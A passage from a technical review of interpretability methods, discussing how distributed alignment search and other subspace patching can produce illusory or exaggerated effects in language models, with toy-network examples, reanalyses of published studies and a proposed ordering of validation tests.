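A head at the last token gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Let a be the gradient of the patched token's score with respect to its state. Copying the whole state changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ). The largest change for any direction is

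½ (a·Δ + |a||Δ|)

This is the earlier result with the head's score in place of the log odds. If the score doesn't depend on the variable, a·Δ is zero and copying the whole state doesn't change the attention, but patching along the halfway direction can still raise it.

For example, suppose a token has an attention weight of 1% and |a||Δ| = 12. Whole-state patching leaves the weight at 1%. Patching along the halfway direction raises the token's score by 6, which multiplies the odds of attending to it by about 400 and raises its weight to 80%. The head now copies mostly from this token, so information in the token's state can reach the output.

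Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. At "cherished" in layer 10, this reduced the effect of the learned direction from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as patching the whole state with attention free to change. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the learned directions' summed excess over whole-state patching, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. At the 4,300 sites where only DAS had a significant positive effect, holding attention fixed removed 75% of the summed DAS effect.

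In the movie example, one trained direction worked when it changed a positive review to a negative one, but moved the answer by only 0.03 T in the opposite case. There it lowered attention to the verb instead of raising it, and an attention weight that is already small can't fall much further. A direction that stored the review's sentiment should work both ways, so averaging over both cases can hide a sign that the direction doesn't store it.

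The calculation above describes only the first layer that reads the patched state, but in the movie example the main rise came one layer later. The formula was also no better than simpler measures, such as the size of Δ, at predicting where the effect of DAS would run through attention. The freezing experiment's evidence that attention matters is therefore stronger than the formula's evidence about where it matters.

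These patches activate a pathway that the model hardly uses on these inputs, as the illusory MLP direction did. The 2023 example relied on an MLP layer's output being added to the residual stream, whereas much of the effect here comes from changing which token an attention head attends to.

### CausalGym's ranking

In an appendix, Arora and colleagues report the effects of whole-state patching for comparison. In one task, the model should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", but with "never" if "The" replaces "No". The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, is right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole state shifts its log odds by 0.10, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.1. DAS shifts the log odds by 5.50, a factor of about 245 in the odds.

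Tanyel and Ayvaz divided all the published scores by those of whole-state patching. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740. Their theory predicts this because DAS is the only method in the ranking whose objective rewards a larger effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in CausalGym's code, which passes the token positions of the base and source sentences in the wrong order. In 19 of the 29 tasks, this makes some patches read or replace the wrong token. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on the five smallest models for which CausalGym reports scores. The effect of patching along the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state effect to 96–98%, and linear probes reached 96–100%. DAS still reached 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state effect. The published scores given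 earlier for the one-billion-parameter model come from the uncorrected code, so they probably understate the simpler methods.

Once the score on the "dog" and "give" control task is subtracted, DAS does better than whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models, according to the published tables.

The comparison still supports some conclusions drawn from DAS. Arora and colleagues had used DAS to trace how a model predicts "any" as a possible continuation of "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". They concluded that information about "No" moves to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1b has its largest effects along the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also produces effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No", where whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T. Holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of the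 DAS effect there, so DAS found the correct path but also included a location that the model had largely stopped using.

### The sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) looks for a single direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. On simple movie reviews in Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction reached 109.8% of the logit difference between the two original runs and a logistic-regression probe reached 71.1%, each at its best layer. The paper's code patches every token position in that layer, so copying the whole state would score exactly 100%.

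Tanyel and Ayvaz reran this code on seven models, with three random starts each. Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, but the uncertainty range, which accounts for choosing the best of many layers, was 85.0% to 137.4%. Each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts. With a correction for the small sample, no model was reliably above 100%. Without it, only Pythia-410m was, with a score of 198.8%.

So in this well-known example, the direction may not really outperform the whole state. The example is also a less direct test of the theory, because the search never optimised the number that the paper reports. The code trains the direction at the adjective alone and then applies it at every position.

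The model may still have a sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues tried the DAS direction on real movie reviews, where it reversed 53.5% of the model's answers, compared with 16.8% for the probe's direction, so its effect carries over to text unlike its training data. But the part of the effect that exceeds copying the whole state can carry over too, so the gap between the two figures doesn't establish that DAS located sentiment more precisely than the probe did.

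### What the comparison leaves open

The theory treats the network as roughly linear over the range of a patch. This approximation works well at the final state but less well in earlier layers, where at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The predicted ranking of sites by excess was also only moderately accurate, with a mean correlation of 0.62. The excess doesn't depend on the approximation, because Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both effects by running the model.

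Their choice of reference, whole-state patching, is more debatable. They take it to measure what the network itself produces at a site. Inside the network, they copied the state only at the last token of a word or phrase and at most one other part of the sentence. If a model stores a variable in three places and any one of them is enough, this method would find no effect at a place that stores it.

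Two signals at one site could also cancel each other out, as in the rival interpretation of the layer 8 MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that later layers receive only the net effect. This is a good reason to deny that the site contributes to the answer on these inputs, but it is compatible with Wu and colleagues' view that a hidden pathway is still worth discovering. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison can't settle whether to call such a pathway an illusion.

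Comparing a direction's effect with the whole-state effect also cannot identify which direction carries the variable, because unit 3 and the illusory direction in the three-unit network both match the whole-state effect exactly. The three-step reporting check that Tanyel and Ayvaz propose therefore assesses the size of an effect, and researchers need other evidence to show that the direction carries the variable.

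The residual direction in GPT-2 Small shows why the two questions should stay separate. Makelov and colleagues trained it with an effect-seeking loss, so it is not surprising that its effect is larger than that of the whole stream. The gradient direction, which involved no such loss, had an effect of 111.5%, below that of the whole stream. Both results fit the theory, but nobody has tested it by retraining the residual direction with a different target. The residual direction's excess of 17 percentage points over the whole stream is evidence neither for nor against the direction. The main evidence for it is which heads write along it and which read from it.

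## Patched states the model does not produce on its own

A subspace patch can also be suspect because it creates a hybrid of the base and source activations that the network may never compute on its own. If so, the way later layers respond to the hybrid may reveal little about how they process normal activations.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use *divergent* for activations that the model does not produce on its own. They studied how often common intervention methods create these activations, when they undermine a conclusion and how to avoid them.

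### Mixing two states

Suppose the activations for one class of inputs have two coordinates, measured from the centre of a disc of radius r that they fill. Let the source be (r, 0) and the base (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each coordinate is within its normal range. Patching is less likely to give a state outside the disc when the pair is nearer the centre. If the activations fill the disc evenly, about one patch in ten ends up outside it.

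Grant and colleagues prove that for a set of activations of almost any other shape, swapping coordinates between points can also produce a point outside the set. The result always stays inside the set only if each value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. If the set also contains the line segment between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. DAS swaps coordinates after a rotation, so the box's sides would have to be parallel to the learned axes. The condition fails if even two features occur only in certain combinations.

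To see whether divergence occurs in practice, they examined three kinds of intervention on language models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions.
- *Sparse autoencoders* break an activation down into a small number of learned features and rebuild it from them. They rebuilt 2,000 activations from the same model.
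- *Boundless DAS* is the version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to patch. They repeated the search for price bounds in Alpaca and collected 1,000 patched activations.

The researchers measured divergence by the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that the points in one cloud would have to travel to turn it into the other. Two samples of normal activations also differ somewhat, so they used the distance between normal samples as a baseline. All three interventions produced distances above this baseline. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their conclusions, since some divergence has no effect on what the network does.

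### Harmless divergence

They call divergence *harmless* to many claims if it lies in the *behavioural nullspace*. A change is in this space if adding it to any activation in the relevant set leaves the output the same. The simplest case is the nullspace of a weight matrix, but some changes can also leave the output of a nonlinear function the same.

For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b rises together with another coordinate a. Normal activations (a, b) might include (1, 1) and (3, 3) but never (3, 1). Copying b from the first into the second produces (3, 1), which is divergent, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive.

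Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A layer that adds two numbers outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (5, −1). Swapping one pair for the other is harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but not if it is about how much each number contributes.

When a patch follows an illusory direction, its movement along the disconnected component is harmless by this definition, because that component lies in the nullspace. The patch as a whole is not harmless, because its movement along the dormant component is divergent and changes the output.

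### Hidden pathways

Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on normal inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three hidden units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs "A" if the three units sum to a positive number, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two normal states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B states.

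| State | (u1, u2, u3) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Average of the two A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |

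Both patches change the answer to "A", but the first does so only through u3, which is zero for every normal state. To check this, the researchers projected the patched state onto the line segment between the two A states. The answer returned to "B", which they took to confirm that the effect came from divergence.

This check proves less than it seems to. The projected state is the average in the last row, which isn't a normal state either, and the network assigns it to B. The second patched state projects to the same point, so it loses its effect too, even though it never used u3.

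A hidden pathway may also change the answer only in contexts that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the network. Its score is u3 + c − 1, where c comes from the context. "A" now scores u1 + u2 + 0.5u3, "B" always scores 0.25, and "A" wins ties with "B". For the first patched state, "A" scores 0.25 and "C" scores c − 0.5, so the answer changes from "A" to "C" when c exceeds 0.75. Normal states produce "C" only when c exceeds 1.25. Testing the patch only in contexts where c is 0.75 or less would miss this difference.

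Their last example needs no unit that is normally silent. The output is

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

On normal inputs, h1 and h2 are always equal, so they cancel and the output depends only on h3 and h4. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h2 from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1, even though h3 and h4 have not changed. Each unit's value occurs on normal inputs, so checking the units one at a time would not reveal that h1 and h2 no longer match.

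The researchers think such cancellation is unlikely in practice, because it would usually require two rows of the preceding weight matrix to be multiples of each other. This is a good reason to expect cancellation to be rare among single units, but a weaker reason to expect the same of learned directions, since any direction with an effect has a cancelling partner if the layer as a whole contributes nothing.

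### Training patches to stay near normal states

One remedy is to penalise divergence during the search. Grant and colleagues do this with the *counterfactual latent loss*, which Grant introduced in earlier work.

1. Patch the activation, and use the causal model to determine which values its variables should now have.
2. Find normal inputs for which the variables have those values, and store their activations at the same site.
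3. Average these activations to obtain a target, h_CL.
4. Compare the patched activation ĥ with the target, using the loss ½|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL). It falls as ĥ moves closer to the target and points in a more similar direction.
5. Multiply this loss by a weight ε, add it to the usual DAS loss, and adjust the alignment by gradient descent.

They first added the loss to the Boundless DAS search in Alpaca. Few of the existing examples had a suitable target, so they generated a prompt to supply one for each patch. In their plots, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance while interchange accuracy stayed about the same.

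In an artificial task, a small network learned to sort activations into ten classes. Each activation had 18 numbers, two of which determined its class while the rest were noise. Here the researchers applied the new loss separately to each variable's subspace, and compared training on this loss alone with training on the ordinary DAS loss. The earth mover's distance along the two meaningful features was 0.007 with the new loss and 0.032 with the DAS loss. Interchange accuracy on classes absent from training was 99.9% with the new loss and 99.7% with the DAS loss, so the new loss removed more than three quarters of the divergence without reducing accuracy.

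Alignments trained with the new loss on one group of classes also did better when tested on another group with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy, and an extra 0.1 of distance was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 3.4 percentage points. These alignments came from three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may account for part of the correlation.

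### What the loss can and cannot separate

The three-unit network is a simple test case, though neither paper on this loss examined it. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the target is (5, 0, 5), the network's normal state for an input of 5.

| Patched direction | Patched state | Output | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 16 |
| Illusory direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 24 |
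| Line of normal states | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 16 |

The DAS loss is the same for the first three directions, but the new loss is lower for unit 3 than for the illusory direction, and lower still for the line of normal states. The cosine term gives the same order. This is an advantage over a search that uses only the output.

However, the loss is the same for unit 3 and unit 1, even though unit 1 has no effect on the output. They are equally far from the target and have the same cosine similarity to it. A search that uses only this loss could therefore choose a direction that follows the variable perfectly but doesn't affect the output. The loss also depends on averages, which may be poor targets. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), but the network classifies that state as B.

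The loss would probably help in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 Small. Copying the whole activation there doesn't weaken the model's preference for the right name, so a patch that closely resembled a normal activation should have little effect too, and raising ε should weaken the illusory direction. The experiments with the loss don't include a layer like this one.

### Matching a prediction instead of maximising a probability

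CDAS, a method that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, changes what the search asks of the output. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, who retested it, Bao and colleagues argue that maximising a probability makes interventions prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the patching rule of DAS but trains the patched model to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. Its loss is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), this is

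½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over all tokens. The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the source run gives "Rome" a probability of 80% and "Paris" the other 20%. A patch that gives "Rome" 95% has a lower cross-entropy than one that gives it 80% (0.05 against 0.22), so training with ordinary DAS leads to the stronger patch. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero at 80% and about 0.03 at 95%, so training with CDAS leads to the patch that matches the source.

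This target largely removed the excess over whole-state patching at the final state, but it does not constrain the activation that produces the prediction. In the three-unit network, the illusory patch produces exactly the source's output, so a loss that compares only outputs is already zero.

The retest found the same weakness in language models. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, even in its best context. CDAS produced a significant effect at 3,720 of these sites, compared with 4,300 for DAS with cross-entropy. The effects were small, with a median across these sites of 0.02 times the total effect, and holding attention fixed removed 68% of their sum. CDAS trains a patch at every site to reproduce the source run's whole prediction, even at sites that contribute nothing to it. Matching a realistic prediction therefore reduces the exaggeration but does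 not ensure that the effect comes from a pathway the model normally uses.

### Normal size and normal location

A patch can activate a dormant pathway without making an unusually large change. When a single learned direction v comes from a rotation, patching moves the activation by |v·Δ|, which is never more than |Δ|, the distance between base and source. The patched state lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from base to source. In the three-unit network, patching along unit 3 or along the illusory direction gives a point on the same sphere, which has centre (3, 0, 3) and radius 2.83.

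Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the scale of natural states. Their movie-review direction did this at "cherished", where it drew the last token's attention to a word that normally gets almost none, and a check on the size of the change would not have flagged it.

Checking the location of the patched state is more demanding, but the result depends on which normal states the researcher compares it with. The patched "women" state looks divergent when compared with a sample of singular subjects, but normal when compared with a broader sample of text. This is an example of the overlap with other inputs that Sutter and colleagues describe. Adding more data, which usually makes a check more reliable, would remove the sign of divergence here.

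Grant and colleagues also propose a check that takes behaviour into account. It fits a flat surface to the nearest normal activations of the intended class, then splits the patched state into its projection on that surface and a remainder. If adding the remainder to many normal activations never changes the output by more than a small tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless.

In the three-unit network, this check classifies unit 3 and the illusory direction the same way. Relative to the line of all normal states, their remainders are (−2, 0, 2) and (1, 2, −1), which raise the output by 2 and 3, so both count as harmful. Relative to only the normal state for an input of 5, their remainders are (−4, 0, 0) and (−2, 2, −4), which don't change the output, so both count as harmless.

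The researchers call the check approximate and acknowledge that they cannot reliably identify harmful divergence. They recommend reporting any divergence outside the nullspace and testing patches in many contexts, though no set of tests can cover every context where a hidden pathway might matter.

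## Which tests separate a used direction from an illusory one

A patch can work by combining two unrelated parts of a direction, one that varies with the concept and one that affects the output. The table uses five examples from earlier sections to compare eight tests for telling such a direction from one that the model uses.

"For" means the result supports the claim that the model uses the direction, and "against" means it counts against that claim. "Not run" means the study that found the direction does not report the test. The results for the three-unit network follow from its weights, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

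| Test | Three-unit network, illusory direction | GPT-2 Small, MLP direction | GPT-2 Small, residual direction | GPT-2 XL, fact directions | Llama, carry map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the nullspace part | For: output stays at 5 (rescaled) | Against: 46.7% falls to 13.5% | For: 140.7% falls only to 127.5% | Against: effect disappears | Not run |
| Copy the whole state | For: also gives 5 | Against: −8% | For: 123.6% | Against: almost no effect | Not run |
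| Ablate | For: output falls to 0 | Not run | Not run | Not run | Against: accuracy falls only from 99.1% to 98.8% |
| Try new inputs | For | For | For | Not run | For |
| Random or arbitrary control | For: a random direction averages a third of the effect | Against: stronger in a random layer | Not run | Not run | Against: the same carry can change the answer by 1 to 9 |
| Trace writers and readers | For | Against: the layer hardly writes the signal | For | Not run | Not run |
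| Compare input and output geometry | Undecided: unit 3 can fail too | Against | For | Not run | Against |
| Measure distance from normal states | Undecided: unit 3 also leaves them | Against: the layer's output leaves its normal range | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Testing on new inputs exposed none of the bad directions. Only the residual direction here has good evidence that a model uses it, and its record has three gaps, so the table is little help in estimating how often each test would reject a good direction.

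### When the whole state has the same effect

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole hidden state catches effects that appear only when the direction is patched alone. This test worked well for the MLP and fact directions, where patching the whole state did almost nothing. It fails in the three-unit network, because patching either the illusory direction or the whole hidden state changes the output from 1 to 5.

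The failure depends on which units the site includes. Copying the whole hidden state has the full effect because it includes unit 3, which carries the input. If the site is only units 1 and 2, copying both leaves the output at 1, so the comparison shows that the direction is illusory.

The same problem should arise in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because a real signal cannot bypass it. Patching the whole state at a site that contains the real signal will usually have a large effect, but patching an illusory direction there can have an equally large one. The comparison is therefore more useful in side branches such as MLP layers than in the residual stream.

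Comparing a direction with whole-state patching can also count against a good direction, for example when the model stores spare copies of the variable elsewhere. The comparison is unfair, too, when the source differs from the base in more than the variable of interest. RAVEL, a benchmark about the attributes of entities such as cities, requires a patch to change one attribute and leave the others alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that whole-state patching is bound to fail this requirement when the source and base differ in other attributes, because it copies every attribute.

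The carry experiment has this problem too. Copying the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 transfers the wrong digits as well as the missing carry. A better source would be 20 + 61, which has the same tens digits as 27 + 64 and an answer with the same last digit, but no carry. Its answer is 81, which is what 27 + 64 should give without the carry, so whole-state patching would be a fair reference.

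Removing the nullspace part of a direction tests only whether the patching effect depends on variation that the next matrix discards. This detects a direction whose varying part is causally disconnected, but it misses parasite features, whose varying part the model may use for some other purpose. In the residual stream, researchers must first decide which later components matter. If they leave out a head that reads the signal, the test could reject a direction the model uses.

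### Ablation is also a patch

Ablation is meant to show whether the behaviour depends on a direction. Researchers usually set the activation's component along the direction to zero, or to its average, and measure how much performance drops.

Ablation can make an illusory direction look used for the same reason that patching can. In the three-unit network, an input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1). Removing the state's component along the illusory direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Removing unit 3 also gives an output of 0, so both appear necessary by this test. But ablating the illusory direction moves unit 2 from 0 to −0.5, which never happens on a normal input. This ablation has the same effect as a patch from an input of 0 and activates the same dormant unit.

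Removing units 1 and 2 together avoids this, because the state becomes (0, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. This is a reason to ablate the whole space spanned by the two suspected halves, as Sutter and colleagues did with the carry plane, and to compare the damage with what results from ablating random spaces of the same size.

The model may still use the space even if ablating it causes only a small drop, since other components may compensate. Ablation also can't test for a behaviour that the model doesn't already show. Sutter and colleagues could not use it on their invented rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, because the unpatched model does not follow that rule.

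### What new inputs can and cannot catch

Testing on new names, templates or sums catches directions that fit chance features of the training pairs. Wu and colleagues found that this test was missing for the fact directions. But an illusory direction can still pass if both of its halves generalise, because the patch will then generalise too.

An average over new inputs can also hide a pattern in the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small on a logic task whose answer is "(A and B) or C". Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found a place before the final output position where patching the answer had an interchange accuracy of about 78%. To look for such a pattern, they linked two inputs whenever patching worked both ways between them, then searched for large groups with at least 98% of the possible links.

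In one group, "A and B" was nearly always false, and in the other it was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer depends only on C, so a direction that stores C looks like one that stores the answer. The direction reached 78% because it worked within each group but mostly failed between them. From this, the researchers concluded that their causal model needed a separate variable for "A and B".

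This method detects a direction with the wrong label. It would also detect a patch that works only one way, like the movie-review direction that turned positive reviews negative but did not turn negative reviews positive. It would not detect the illusory direction in the three-unit network, because patching that direction works both ways for every pair.

### Three kinds of control

A random-subspace control replaces the learned direction with a random one. Almost any successful search will find a direction with a larger effect than this control. To a first approximation, the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so a random direction in a 768-dimensional stream has on average 1/768 of that effect, or 0.13%. The control is more useful for finding faults in the set-up, since a large effect from a random direction suggests that something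 besides the chosen subspace is changing the answer.

Randomising a model's weights tests whether the result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several versions, from randomising the whole network to using partly trained checkpoints, and each tests something different. Randomising only the MLP in GPT-2 Small was informative because the rest of the circuit stayed in place, while a fully random model would have had no position signal to exploit.

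The same paper calls passing such a comparison "a low bar", and parasite features show why. A trained model has learned a gender direction and a number direction, while a random model probably has neither in a usable form. A search that joins the two directions could therefore do much better in the trained model, even though the model never connects them.

A stricter control uses an arbitrary target: the researcher keeps the model and inputs the same but trains the patch to produce an outcome that no sensible algorithm would, such as adding 7 when there is a carry. If the patch succeeds, this weakens the evidence for the original variable but doesn't show that the variable is absent.

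### Writers, readers and boundaries

Tracing gave the most specific evidence for the residual direction in GPT-2 Small. It detects a direction that affects the output only when someone patches it, like the one in the MLP. But it is hard to apply when many components each contribute weakly to a signal, so it could miss a direction that the model uses.

An illusory direction can pass a test for whether something writes to it and something reads it. In the three-unit network, the hidden state varies along the illusory direction and the output responds to movement along it, but the variation and the response come from different units. Similarity to the gradient also fails to separate used directions from illusory ones, since the illusory direction has a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the output weights, while unit 3 has only 0.45.

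The geometric test covers both halves at once by checking whether normal inputs already lie in the regions where the model gives the matching answers. Sutter and colleagues included a positive control, which most of the other tests lack. The prompts for ordinary number agreement passed, while the carry prompts failed.

This test's weakness is that its result depends on which plane is chosen. In the plane of units 1 and 2, normal states vary along one axis and the output responds only to the other, so the illusory direction fails. But the rotation described earlier puts unit 3 in a plane with the same pattern, so unit 3 fails there too. Removing that whole plane also leaves the output unchanged. None of the eight tests can separate the two directions in this network without a prior assumption about which units belong together. Real models have more structure that can inform this assumption,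 such as the boundary between an MLP layer and the residual stream.

Distance from normal states works best as a warning, because a patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying close to normal states, and patching a good direction such as unit 3 can produce a state far from them.

### The three-step reporting check

Control tasks and random networks show how much a search can achieve on a whole task or in a whole network, but not how much the trained model itself produces at one place. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting a check for this alongside any published effect of a learned direction.

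1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with its uncertainty. Inside the network, try the place alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the version that gives it the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
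3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with later attention weights held at their base values. One row of their table covers the verb "cherished" in a movie review, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each effect is divided by the total effect of changing the input.

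| Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.102 (95% interval 0.093 to 0.110) | 8.5 | 0.09 |

Whole-state patching has a small but reliable effect here, so step 2 applies. About a tenth of the total effect passes through this word, and about another three quarters comes from the choice of direction. Holding attention fixed removes 89% of the learned effect, so most of it runs through attention.

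The attention result shows how much of a direction's effect passes through attention, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the direction is illusory. In another example, the prompt is "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". At the last word in layer 12, patching the learned direction has an effect of 0.49, while patching the whole state has no reliable effect. The direction fails step 3 even though fixing attention removes only 12% of its effect.

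The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released a library, OwnEffect, that computes the numbers. On the published averages for GPT-2 Small, the check would stop at step 3 for the MLP direction and give the residual direction a ratio of 1.14, a slight excess.

### Controls in two studies from 2026

*One mechanism for many mental spaces*, from July 2026, shows why a baseline matters. Its prompts give an object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The study used DAS to find a subspace that determines which colour the model reports when the cup is mentioned again.

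In Qwen2.5-3B, a single learned direction switched the model to the painting's colour in 88.3% of new cases, and a four-dimensional subspace did so every time. But a random direction and the difference between the two conditions' means each succeeded in 58.3% of cases. The study attributes this high baseline to the patch leaking the painting's colour regardless of the direction used. The single learned direction therefore beat the baseline by 30 percentage points.

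A single random direction would have been an unreliable baseline. In a related steering test, three random directions switched the colour at rates ranging from 2% to 57%. The study used 20 random directions in that test, and its hand-built direction, which switched the colour in 48% of cases, fell within their range.

The study also trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it to others, such as beliefs and past events. It measured transfer by

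(success on other contexts − random success) / (success on the same context − random success)

and decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The three models scored 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. This is a much more demanding prediction than success on new cups and colours. However, the main comparison of subspaces has no row for whole-state patching, so it doesn't show how much of the control the model itself exerts at that place. Training a subspace to produce a colour that the prompt never mentions would be a useful further control.

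Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested whether subspaces found for different variables were distinct. A model reads that a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she", and must then choose a pronoun for the technician. It might recall the technician's stated pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or follow a stereotype about the job. The researchers ran a version of DAS for each mechanism on three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism.

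In Qwen2.5-7B, all nine searches reached an interchange accuracy of at least 82%, so accuracy alone would have supported every hypothesis. Trinley and colleagues treat these scores as evidence that each subspace is sufficient to change the pronoun, but not that the subspaces are distinct. They then froze each subspace and tested it on all three datasets.

The subspace for recency was often specific. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 99% on the dataset that isolates recency and 12% and 0% on the other two. The subspaces for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B, the stated-pronoun subspace scored 94% on the dataset meant to isolate stereotypes, while the stereotype subspace scored 81%. This test detects when a subspace does more than its label suggests, but evidence from normal runs is needed to show that the unpatched model uses the subspace.

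### An order for the tests

The steps below support progressively stronger claims. Whole-state patching needs no training, so in practice it makes sense to run it before searching for a direction.

1. *Patch new inputs.* Train the subspace on many pairs, test it on new ones in both roles (base and source), and compare it with several random subspaces of the same size. Success licenses a claim of steering: on inputs like these, patching the subspace changes the output in the predicted way. Someone who only wants to control the model can stop here. The fact directions have not yet passed this step.

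2. *Try to make the search succeed when it shouldn't.* Use arbitrary targets, random weights where they make sense, and datasets that isolate competing variables. If the real target does much better than these controls, the result licenses a claim of sufficiency: copying this subspace is enough to transfer the proposed variable, and the search could not have done as much for any variable. The carry map fails here, as does the MLP direction.

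3. *Compare with the whole state.* Use pairs that differ only in the variable and follow the three-step check. A reliable whole-state effect licenses the claim that the model passes relevant information through this site, but not yet that the learned direction carries it.

4. *Separate what varies from what has an effect.* Remove the nullspace part where there is a clear nullspace, and map where normal inputs lie relative to changes in the output. Check the patched states for unusual activations as well. If the normal difference between inputs already produces the effect along this direction, that licenses the claim that the patch doesn't depend on joining two unrelated parts.

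5. *Look for the direction at work in normal runs.* Find the components that write the variable along it and those that read it, then ablate the whole subspace and compare the damage with that from random subspaces. Together with the earlier steps, a traced route licenses a claim of use by the model. Damage from the ablation adds that the behaviour depends on the subspace, while a lack of damage leaves open that the model uses it alongside a backup. The residual direction has the traced route, but it still lacks the ablation and the controls in step 2.
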